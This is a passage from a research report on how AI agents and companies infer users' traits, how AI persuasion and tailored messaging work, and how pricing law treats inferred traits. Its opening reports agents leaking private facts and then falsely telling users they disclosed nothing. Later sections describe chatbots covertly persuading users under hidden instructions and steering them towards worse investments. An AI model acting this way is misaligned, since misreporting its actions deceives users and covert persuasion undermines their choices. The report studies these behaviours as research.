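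In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent ended by wrongly assuring the user that it had disclosed nothing. In one, Claude told the user that it had "only used that information internally to pick the correct guide to open," but the guide was a help page for a particular subscription plan, and the website had a record of Claude opening it.

How much agents revealed depended heavily on the kind of fact. Shahriar and colleagues measured how much more often agents chose the revealing option when given a fact about the user than when given no information about them. The increase averaged 83 percentage points for facts such as occupation and subscription plan, but less than 3 points for the user's bank or health provider. In the health-provider scenario, agents usually typed in the details instead of importing them from the provider. The agents apparently treated importing medical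 records as a disclosure, but often did not treat opening a page for teachers as one.

The websites were simple imitations, and the private option never had a downside for the user. On a real site, registering through the union might bring a discount. An agent that gave up the discount to protect her privacy would be making a tradeoff for her that she might not agree with.

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, a related study published in November, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested four agents with three language models each to see whether they could infer what a user had asked from the pages the agent chose to open. For most questions, the agent left a usable trail, and in those cases they recovered the subjects of the questions with an average F1 of 0.89 on one set. They also reconstructed profiles of 26 test users, including interests and preferences, with an F1 of 0.80. Four existing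 defences changed these scores by at most 0.03. Such defences mostly check for private text leaving the system or actions that do not fit the task, and opening a relevant page involves neither. A new defence, which fetches pages without regard to the user's private information and selects from them out of sight, reduced both scores to 0.39.

An internet provider can infer some of a user's traits from their agent's traffic, even if it controls none of the websites. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) recovered up to 19 of 32 traits of invented users from only the addresses that research agents visited and the times of the visits. These agents visit 70 to 140 sites, so they leave a fuller trail than a person who looks at a few pages.

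Commercial browsing agents differ in how much they reveal about their users. *SPILLage* (2026) describes a small test of three such agents on ten shopping tasks that came with irrelevant personal details. Brave's agent and ChatGPT Atlas searched only for what the user needed. Perplexity's Comet sometimes pasted large parts of the conversation, including details of medication and past trauma, into a shop's search box.

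### Facts and tradeoffs

All of these studies measured leaks of facts (such as the name of a user's health provider), interests or general preferences. An agent's choices could also reveal tradeoffs, such as how much a user will pay to avoid a delay. Suppose her agent pays $60 extra for a flight that arrives two hours earlier, but on another trip refuses to pay $120 extra to save two hours. If the agent represents her accurately, an hour is worth between $30 and $60 to her. A travel site that saw both choices could use that range to decide what to charge her for a faster flight.

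Alavi and Nozari (2026) come closest to measuring such a leak in *When Agents Shop for You*. They invented headphone shoppers, each with a maximum price between $50 and $500, and had an AI agent shop for each one. Some agents received only a description of the shopper, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile. Others received the maximum price and an instruction to keep it secret. Another AI system then read the agent's conversation with the seller and estimated the shopper's maximum.

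When the agent had only a description, the estimate of the most the shopper would pay rose by about $1 for every $1 increase in the actual amount. When the agent had a secret number, the estimate rose by only 21 cents. With descriptions, the figure was still 93 cents after the researchers removed clues such as the shopper's job and possessions from the conversation, because the agent's questions also revealed what the shopper would pay. For example, an agent that asks whether better sound is worth another $40 is probably not shopping for someone who cares a lot about sound quality.

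This is weaker evidence of a leaked tradeoff than it seems. Alavi and Nozari decided what each kind of shopper would pay, and the same small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the buyer, the seller and the judge. The test therefore shows that the model can recognise its own idea of a graduate student. A real student who loves music and would pay $300 might look just like one who would pay $50. The judge was predicting from correlates, and it did much worse when it had to recover an actual number.

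Bargaining can reveal the most a person will pay more directly. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, gives the example of an agent that offers $2,600 for health insurance, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking steps suggest a limit near $3,000. In 3,000 simulated negotiations with limits between $2,000 and $8,000, standard machine-learning programs estimated the limit to within about $300 in 82% to 83% of cases. Adding random variation to the offers made the estimates much less accurate. The simulated agents all used one formula that moved their offers towards the limit, and real agents might not do this. A person's limit may also depend more on how much money she has than on how much she values insurance.

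None of these studies tested whether an agent's choices reveal how its user hedges. If an agent pays extra for a refundable fare, the airline sees only the purchase, so, like an insurer, it cannot tell whether the user is likely to cancel or just dislikes risk. The agent may have seen the user's calendar and know which it is.

An agent may also be wrong about the person it acts for, as GPT-5 was about some of the simulated investors it advised. An outsider who studied that advice would learn the model's assumptions about its clients and could easily mistake them for what the clients wanted.

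## Experiments on using inferred traits to influence people

An outsider who learns what a person values, whether from their purchases or from their AI agent's behaviour, may try to use that knowledge to influence what they do. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model that understands a user's values and emotional weaknesses could craft the arguments most likely to persuade them.

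To influence a person using an inferred value, an AI system would have to infer the value, fit a message or offer to it, and get her to act differently than she would have after the best message or offer designed for everyone. Most experiments test only one or two of these steps.

Comparing a fitted message with no message, rather than with the best general message, can overstate the value of knowing people's traits. Suppose 4% of a shop's customers buy an extended warranty without any letter, 10% buy one after the best standard letter, and 12% buy one after a letter fitted to their attitude to risk. The fitted letter triples sales, but only 2 of the 8 extra percentage points come from knowing customers' attitudes. The gain also depends on how often the shop judges those attitudes correctly. If a correctly fitted letter adds 3 points to the standard letter's sales and a wrongly fitted one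 loses 3, a shop that is right 60% of the time gains only 0.6 points, while one that is right 90% of the time gains 2.4. Predictions of risk-taking from official records were closer to 60% accuracy than to 90%.

### Steering choices with a model of the chooser

A system can also steer people without inferring any value. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a small neural network to predict people's next moves in a simple game from records of their play. They trained a second program, the adversary, to push the network towards a chosen behaviour. The adversary could practise on the network hundreds of thousands of times, which would have been impractical with people. Finally, it played against new participants.

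In one game, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. An adversary tried to make them prefer one square, though it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. People chose the target square 70% of the time. The adversary assigned that square's rewards to rounds when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards in rounds when the person was unlikely to choose that one.

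In another game, people had to press a key when they saw common shapes and not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. The 139 people who played against it made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The last game involved trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could send some to the adversary. The experimenter tripled this amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then sharply cut its repayments once people trusted it. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary to equalise the two players' earnings, and it narrowed the gap.

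These experiments showed that a model of human behaviour can help to steer people who weren't in its training data. But the model predicted moves without identifying what anyone valued, and the players had only cents at stake. The researchers also compared the adversary with random play or an even split, not with the best fixed strategy. In the game with the rare shapes, the adversary received no information about the player's responses. It succeeded by exploiting many people's tendency to make more mistakes late in the game.

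Researchers have since applied the same approach to the explanations that AI systems give with their advice. They modelled how people respond to these explanations, then altered the explanations to nudge people towards particular decisions.

### Adverts matched to personality

In 2017 Sandra Matz and three colleagues tried all three steps on Facebook, using personality instead of values. They used people's Likes to find audiences that were probably extraverted or introverted, or high or low in openness to new experiences, and showed them adverts written for one type or the other. The campaigns reached more than 3.5 million people. Matched adverts produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or general ones. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites this work as evidence that matching an advert to an inferred personality can affect behaviour.

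The percentages are based on few buyers. A campaign for a beauty retailer reached about 3.1 million people, of whom 390 bought something. Comparing tailored adverts with mismatched ones can also exaggerate the benefit of tailoring, because an advert written for the opposite personality may do worse than an ordinary one.

Dean Eckles and two other researchers raised a more serious objection in 2018. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Facebook selects which members of that audience see each advert, favouring those it predicts will respond. The extraverts who saw the matched advert may therefore have differed from those who saw the mismatched one. If older women were more likely to buy, for example, and Facebook happened to show them the matched advert more often, that advert would sell more even if its wording made no difference. Matz and her colleagues replied that Facebook's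 algorithms were highly unlikely to explain their results. An experiment that randomly assigned individual people to adverts would settle the question.

### Political messages: personal data or better arguments?

Language models make it easy to write a different political message for every voter. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested whether this tailoring makes messages more persuasive, in an experiment with 8,587 people. GPT-4 wrote some messages using the reader's demographic and political details and others without them. The messages changed people's opinions, but on average the tailored ones were not significantly more persuasive than the others.

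Some evidence does suggest that tailoring can make messages more persuasive. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which people rated political adverts matched to their personality as more persuasive than mismatched ones, though a rating is weaker evidence than a change of mind. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, mention a 2023 study in which the benefit of tailoring depended on the issue. Opinions on an immigration policy shifted clearly only with tailoring, while opinions on a universal basic income shifted either way.

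In conversations, how a company trains and instructs a model seems to affect persuasion more than personal data does. In three experiments published by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, nearly 77,000 people each talked with one of 19 models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions up to 27%. Personalisation had a smaller effect.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how well an AI system can persuade people by relying on information. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation. Some talked with one of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved them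 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can say. When limited to the debaters' speed and message length, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

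Appeals to a person's values did not give the human persuaders a similar advantage. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. This evidence is only suggestive, because the persuaders chose their own strategies and the researchers grouped several strategies together.

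Persuasiveness also depends on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. A campaign with a limited budget might therefore gain more from a better model than from a database of voters' traits. However, a model without a profile may still tailor its replies to what someone writes, and these comparisons do not isolate the effect of that tailoring.

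### When the persuader has to discover the values

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) separate the ability to infer someone's values from the ability to use those values to persuade them. They designed a game in which one player tries to persuade another to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things that the other player may like or dislike, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them.

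The persuader knows all nine effects, while the other player knows only five and at first favours a proposal the persuader doesn't want. Learning two of the other four effects would make her prefer the persuader's choice, but learning all four would make her prefer a third proposal, which the persuader doesn't want either. To win, the persuader must work out what she values and knows, then reveal only the effects that help.

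The researchers first used a simple program as the other player. It answered questions truthfully and changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal better by its assigned values. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, won 65% of games when it could see the program's values and knowledge, but only 6% when it had to discover them. Human persuaders won 22% and 29% of games in these two conditions, respectively. When the values were hidden, o3 asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts.

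The result changed when people took the program's place and played the role of someone with assigned values. o3 won 51% of games without seeing those values, and seeing them did not help it significantly. Human persuaders won about a third of their games either way. The role-players may have volunteered useful information or responded to o3's rhetoric, which the program could not do. But o3 played only 78 of these games, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit from knowing the values.

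In another experiment, where people acted on their own opinions, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, significantly so when both could see the person's answers to related survey questions. That comparison doesn't show that the answers made o3 more persuasive. Newer models may also be better at discovering what someone values.

### Tailored advice about money

In the test closest to the decisions in this report, Rahman and colleagues asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The researchers chose companies with comparable prospects and assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to defend, regardless of what the participant thought.

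For half of the participants, the AI linked its arguments to their job, income, household and values, which they had described in a questionnaire. For example, it might say that someone would "rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip." The other half received the same evidence in the same order without these links. With the links, 59% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35% without them. The links roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking (95% confidence interval: 1.2 to 3.4 times). Matching the AI's tone to the participant's personality made no reliable difference.

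This is good evidence that personal details can affect a financial judgement, but the researchers did not have to infer anyone's values. They also combined values with facts such as occupation and income, so it is unclear which mattered. A reply that mentions someone's job may hold their attention even if it misjudges what they want. The general version may also have been weaker than it could have been, since the instructions called for a flat tone in half of the conversations and the same sequence of arguments in all of them.

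No published experiment appears to have carried out all three steps with an attitude to risk or a value tradeoff inferred from people's choices. In a related study, *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), 547 participants answered questions about risk and chose between guaranteed payments and gambles. In one experiment, they also described dilemmas from their own lives, such as whether to start a new career, and rated two AI-written responses to each. These ratings do not show whether the advice would change what participants do.

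A direct test would start by estimating each client's risk aversion from her past investments. Researchers would then randomly give her the best general recommendation, one fitted to her own estimate, or one fitted to another client's. The last group would show whether the inference has to be correct or whether any message that looks personal works as well. The test would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sales from 10% to 12%. A study the size of Rahman and colleagues' could detect only a much larger effect.

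### Persuasion in ordinary use

In most of these experiments, researchers choose a subject and pay people to discuss it. Velez and colleagues instead built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the test began and eight weeks afterwards. They also paid the participants, but let them decide what to talk about.

In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's earlier opinion on a universal basic income whenever a natural opening arose. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end:

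| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on a three-question scale (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median number of words in sentences naming the policy, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The estimate of 1 percentage point has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on support for the payment could be zero. The three-question scale, which is more precise, suggests a small real effect.

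The main difficulty was finding opportunities to raise the policy. The chatbot did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. But this rarity does not fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who did receive the covert arguments moved by about 0.07 standard deviations, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more of the arguments but were no more persuaded.

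Timing probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. The effect of open persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the average effect of talking with an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

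Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success at persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world. The experiment by Velez and colleagues supports this for covert political persuasion, but it did not test whether knowing people's values would make the chatbot more persuasive. The chatbot used each person's stated opinion only to decide which side to argue.

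Decisions about money may give a chatbot more chances to influence people. In this experiment, 4.5% of conversations concerned everyday money and work, compared with 0.04% for abortion. Someone who asks which insurance policy to buy has already raised the subject and expects a recommendation, so a company would not need to hide that its chatbot was giving advice.

### Persuasion and manipulation

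Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. A message tailored to someone's traits can do either. An insurer that knows a customer dreads a large bill could explain accurately how a policy would limit her losses, or it could exaggerate the chance of a loss because it knows the warning will frighten her.

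Moore and colleagues' game falls between these examples. A persuader can win using only true statements, by withholding facts that would lead the other player to choose differently. The other player can inspect only the facts she is given. Knowing her values helps the persuader choose which facts to withhold.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better than the other. No reasonable attitude to risk could justify choosing the worse fund, so the researchers could tell whether advice had harmed someone without knowing her preferences. A chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered the share by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers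 presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. A seller may therefore be able to steer customers towards a bad product without learning how they feel about risk.

Restricting a model to the truth can prevent some manipulation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theories as well as lower it. When told to give only accurate information, the models were much less effective at promoting the theories. A model following this rule could still leave out inconvenient facts.

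Users' own judgements offer limited protection. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study noticed the personalisation and said it had influenced them more, but they did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or its advice as better, so a company that monitored only satisfaction scores would miss the change in their decisions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation.

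In the eight-week experiment, people who received covert arguments rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect covert persuasion by checking whether a chatbot's answers to the same questions become more political. Tailoring would make such audits harder. If a chatbot exaggerated risks only to users it had identified as cautious, an auditor with a blank account would miss it and would need accounts with different histories to detect it.

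## Inferred traits in pricing, insurance and gambling, and what the law allows

Surveillance pricing means using personal data about a consumer to set the price or offer that consumer sees. Companies have an obvious reason to use what they infer about their customers, but they seldom explain how they set a price or choose an offer. Outsiders know about the practice mainly from documents that regulators and courts have forced companies to hand over, and from tests in which people compare the prices they see. People who compare prices may find that a shop charged them different amounts without learning why.

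### What companies told the US regulator

In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered eight companies that sell pricing tools or advice to describe their products. Six months later, the FTC (2025) published its staff's early findings, based on documents from six of the companies, including Mastercard, McKinsey and the pricing software firm Revionics. Together the six had at least 250 clients, among them grocery stores, clothes shops, credit card issuers, online casinos and sports betting companies.

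Some of the tools only help a chain set one price for each store. Others record what each website visitor does, such as how far she scrolls or whether she leaves an item in her basket without buying it. They can combine this with her past purchases and data from brokers, then sort customers into groups so that a shop can show each group different coupons, products or prices. The figure of 250 clients therefore doesn't measure how many companies set prices for individuals.

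One of the staff's examples comes close to a value tradeoff. A parent who pays for fast delivery of infant formula gives up money to save time, and a shop could infer that she is in a rush and will not mind higher prices. But she may have run out of formula that morning and otherwise be careful with money. The staff also imagined a betting website that detects a visitor moving his cursor to close the page and shows him popular sporting events to keep him there, and a pharmacy that leaves regular customers out of a promotion because they will probably buy anyway.

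FTC staff invented these cases to show what the tools could do, and did not report that any company had done these things. Some suppliers objected that their products were not designed or used to set individual prices. Several said that their tools helped clients' revenue grow by 2% to 5%, but suppliers have an incentive to quote flattering figures, and this one doesn't separate the effect of personalised prices from that of better pricing in general.

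*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) objected to publishing hypothetical cases in place of robust factual findings. Ferguson has since become the FTC's chairman, and by August 2026 the agency had still not released a full report, according to TechSpot. That month it issued a draft policy, *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), in which it acknowledged that the extent of the practice "is not well understood." In October it ordered nine more companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

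Congress is investigating too. The House Oversight Committee (2026) reported in September that several of the companies it had approached own patents on technology for tracking shoppers' behaviour. Companies often patent things they never use, so the patents are evidence of capability and interest but only weak evidence of use.

### Comparing prices

Shoppers can test a company's pricing without its cooperation. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and two other American organisations published a study in which 437 volunteers looked at the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart at the same time. They saw more than one price for about three quarters of the products, and the highest price was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said it had assigned the prices at random and had not used personal data. It ended its price tests later that month.

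If Instacart's account is right, this was not surveillance pricing. But a shop that varies its prices and records who buys at each price has the data to estimate how sensitive its customers are to price. The test produced no evidence that Instacart had made such estimates.

To detect personalised pricing, an auditor has to change one fact about the shopper at a time. In 2025 a reporter in San Francisco changed the location of a web browser and found that hotel booking sites offered the same New York rooms for less to customers who seemed to be in Phoenix or the Midwest. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes this test and several weaker pieces of evidence. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit over prices that differed between its car park and its stores, but the settlement left the claims unproven. A whistleblower alleged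 that a major ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Advocates have long accused the supermarket chain Kroger of personalising prices. Kroger denies this, although Consumer Reports found that the chain tracks shoppers and sells data about them for advertising.

Smalley concludes that many people suspect grocery stores, airlines and ride-hailing companies of tailoring prices to individual customers, but that public evidence is limited. The existing evidence concerns customers' location and circumstances. For example, someone whose phone is dying will pay more to get home whether she is cautious or reckless.

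Testing for an inferred attitude to risk would take more work. An auditor could build two otherwise identical accounts, one that buys refundable fares and extended warranties and one that always declines them. After some months, the auditor would compare the price each account is offered for a new warranty. No published audit appears to have done this.

### Who pays less

In response to alarm about surveillance pricing, economists have argued that personalised prices can lower some people's bills. Whether they do depends on the single price everyone would otherwise pay.

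Suppose a warranty costs a shop $30 to provide, and cautious customers will pay up to $90 for it while relaxed ones will pay up to $50. If six in ten customers are cautious, the shop's best single price is $90, and the relaxed customers go without. If the shop could tell the two groups apart, it might offer the relaxed customers the warranty for $45, which would benefit them without raising anyone else's price. But if only two in ten customers are cautious, the best single price is $50. A shop that could identify the cautious customers would then raise their price towards $90 and have no reason to lower the price for the others.

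In 2023 Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra published the results of a pricing experiment on real customers of ZipRecruiter, a company that charges businesses to advertise jobs. The company first offered new customers random prices. The researchers used the results to predict how customers with different characteristics would respond, then tested personalised prices on other customers. They estimated that personalised prices would raise profits by 19% compared with the best single price. Customers as a whole would be worse off, though more than 60% of them would pay less. The customers were businesses, so the study provides little evidence about how personalised pricing would affect households.

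A 2025 study by Nicholas Buchholz and colleagues is more closely related to values. They analysed a taxi app whose passengers choose between offers with different prices and waiting times, and used these choices to estimate how much each passenger would pay to avoid waiting. They calculated that passengers would be about 2.5% worse off overall if the app used these estimates to set prices. Those prices would depend on an inferred tradeoff between money and time, but the passengers knew the waiting times, so they were not hedging against uncertainty.

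The FTC cites research finding that consumers can be worse off when only some companies in a market can personalise their prices than when all or none can. The agency says the limited evidence suggests that personalised pricing probably raises profits, helps some consumers at the expense of others, and becomes less likely to benefit consumers as it grows more sophisticated.

### Insurers that charged loyal customers more

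The evidence from British insurance is much firmer. In 2018 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the industry, began to study how companies priced home and car policies. It found that insurers attracted new customers with low prices and then raised them at renewal, with larger increases for customers whom their models predicted were unlikely to switch, whatever the reason. The average new customer paid £130 for home insurance, while the average for those who had stayed more than five years was £238. Differences in risk could account for some of that gap, so the FCA also compared premiums with the cost of covering each customer. It calculated that six million policyholders were paying high prices and would have saved £1.2 billion a year in total, or about £200 each, if they had paid the average for their risk.

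Since January 2022, British home and car insurers have not been allowed to quote renewing customers more than equivalent new customers who buy in the same way. The FCA expected this to save consumers £4.2 billion over ten years. It also expected some of the cheapest deals to disappear, since loyal customers had been paying for them. The economists' argument was partly right here, because personalised prices had lowered bills for people who switched every year.

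The renewal rule compares prices for existing and new customers, so it would not stop an insurer from charging cautious people more. Suppose two women are equally likely to make a claim, but an insurer's model suggests that one of them dreads a large loss. The insurer quotes her £340 and the other woman £300. It complies with the rule as long as it would also quote £340 to a new customer with her characteristics. A regulator could still challenge the price under other British rules that require insurance to offer fair value.

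### A gambler's profile

A bookmaker's customers do the opposite of hedging: they pay to take on risk. The bookmaker is unusually well placed to study their attitudes because it sets the odds and has a record of every bet. A British lawsuit has revealed some of what one company did with such a record.

A man known in court as RTM gambled compulsively with Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019. He later sued the company over its use of his data and the marketing it had sent him. According to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, trial evidence showed that the company kept about 500 continuously updated data points on each customer. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* describes models the company built from such data. One estimated how likely customers who bet outside matches were to also bet during them, so that the marketing team could encourage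 the most receptive. Another estimated how likely bingo players were to try side games. Neither model needed to identify whether a customer enjoyed risk or was unable to stop gambling.

The company's models marked RTM as a "high-value" customer. Its system for stopping marketing to people at high risk of harm never identified him as one of them. Computer Weekly reports that the system relied on financial thresholds that a man of his modest means could not have reached, even while gambling all the money he could find. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be those most at risk.

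In January 2025 the High Court ruled for RTM. The case depended on whether he had given valid consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law and the model for the UK's, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. RTM had clicked the buttons the website showed him, but the judge found that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose, and that his consent therefore did not make the profiling and marketing lawful.

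The Court of Appeal unanimously overturned this ruling in April 2026. Under its judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), a company has to prove that a person did something that signified agreement, such as ticking a box, and that the circumstances met each part of the definition of consent. The company does not have to prove what the person was thinking, and the person's vulnerability is irrelevant to whether they consented. Lord Justice Warby, who gave the main judgment, thought the High Court's test would leave businesses unable to tell whether they had consent. He also doubted that judges should stretch the idea of consent to make up for gaps in gambling regulation.

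The appeal also corrected part of the account of the facts. There was no evidence that the company had used cookies, the small files that track people's browsing, to personalise the emails, calls and offers RTM complained of. It had built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions, so someone who refused every cookie would still have supplied most of the material by placing bets.

RTM asked the UK Supreme Court to rule on whether consent has a subjective side, among other questions. In September 2026, the court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) recorded that the court had granted permission to appeal in part. RTM also argues that the company processed his data unfairly, and that the data revealed an addiction and so deserved the stricter legal protection given to health information. The courts have not yet decided either claim.

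The fairness claim could matter for inferences in general. Lord Justice Warby rejected the idea that a company's knowledge of a customer's condition affects whether he consented, but suggested that using his data might be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that something was compromising his ability to choose. The company's lawyers accepted that its commercial interests could not justify marketing to someone it had grounds to know was a problem gambler. On this view, a company with better models would have greater responsibility, because if it can predict a customer's next bet, it will find it hard to claim that it could not have noticed his addiction.

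### European law on inferred traits

In the EU, an estimate of a person's attitude to risk is almost certainly personal data. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, and lists preferences, behaviour and economic situation among the things a profile can predict. A company that scores customers on how cautious they are therefore needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the customers' interests. It must also stop using a customer's score for direct marketing if that customer objects.

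The GDPR has much stricter rules for data that reveal sensitive subjects, including health, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership and sexual orientation. A company generally needs explicit consent, or another specific exception, to process such data. The EU's Digital Services Act also bans online platforms from using such data to target advertisements.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice extend this protection to inferences. In case C-184/20, decided in 2022, a Lithuanian official objected to publishing a declaration of interests that named his partner. The court held that a partner's name was sensitive because a reader could deduce sexual orientation from it. Case C-21/23, decided in 2024, concerned online orders for medicines that only pharmacies may sell. The court held that a probable link to the customer's health made the orders health data,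 even if the medicines needed no prescription and the customer might be buying for someone else.

These rulings would benefit the union member whose AI agent registered her for an event through her union, and the Amazon customer who bought a sharps container. An attitude to risk is not on the list. It might be protected indirectly if a company derived it from medical records or used it to guess someone's political party. A lawyer could also argue that how a person weighs freedom against public health, as in the quarantine example, is a political opinion or a philosophical belief. That argument seems far weaker for a preference between insurance deductibles.

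In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that the stricter rules can apply whether or not the information revealed is correct. Oddly, this means that a wrong guess about a woman's politics can receive more protection than an accurate estimate of how much she will pay to avoid a loss, although a seller would usually find the estimate more useful.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. An earlier leaked draft would have limited the stricter rules to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, which would have undone much of the effect of these rulings. The published proposal omits that change but includes a new exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite its developer's efforts to keep them out.

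Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. An AI sales agent that exaggerated the danger of flooding to customers it had scored as cautious might break this rule. But if each of them lost only £40 on an overpriced policy, the harm might not count as significant. An agent that told the truth and used the scores only to choose which customers to approach would probably not break the rule.

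A second ban in the Act covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. Poverty may count as such a vulnerability, but an unusual dislike of risk does not. A household that chooses a low deductible because it is short of cash could therefore have protection that an equally cautious rich household lacks.

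Since 2022, EU consumer law has required online traders to tell consumers when they have personalised a price by automated means. The rule applies whatever trait the trader used, so it would cover a price based on a consumer's attitude to risk. However, the trader does not have to name the trait, and the rule does not cover gambling.

### American law

No general US law bans personalised prices, and the FTC acknowledges that Congress has not given it the power to impose a ban. Members of Congress have introduced several bills, including the One Fair Price Act. States and cities have moved faster. Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues (2026), in *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing*, counted more than 50 bills pending in 26 states in August. The main measures stood as follows in mid-November 2026, when the privacy group EPIC was still urging New York's mayor to sign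 the city's ban, according to EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*:

| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Companies must disclose that an algorithm set a price using personal data | In force since November 2025 |
| New York State | Ban on surveillance pricing | Passed in June 2026, unsigned by the governor |
| Maryland | Food shops and delivery services may not use personal data to charge people more for food | In force since October 2026 |
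| Seattle | Ban on surveillance pricing | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York City | Ban, with fines of up to $1,000 for each violation | Passed by the council, awaiting the mayor |
| Connecticut | Ban for retailers and delivery services, disclosure for other businesses | Takes effect in July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Ban for groceries and other food, and customers can sue | Takes effect in August 2027 |

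California nearly joined them with Assembly Bill 2564, which would have stopped retailers from using personal information such as age, race or browsing habits to customise prices, according to KALW's *California lawmakers have passed a bill to ban surveillance pricing* (2026). Both houses passed it, but the Assembly had to approve the final version by midnight on 31 August and ran out of time, according to Gizmodo's *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk*. The state's retailers said they hoped to start the next year with the points everyone agreed on.

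These rules govern a company's use of personal data, regardless of what it infers from them. Once Connecticut's law takes effect, a shop there that charged a customer more for a warranty because her purchases suggested caution would therefore seem to break it, whether or not caution counts as a sensitive trait. In this respect the American bans reach further than Europe's list of sensitive subjects, but they are narrower in other ways. Maryland's and New Jersey's cover only food, and a customer's attitude to risk is worth more to sellers of some other products. A ban on personalised prices may also leave a shop free to choose which products it shows a customer first. FTC staff described a hypothetical shop that shows new parents expensive thermometers at the top of the page.

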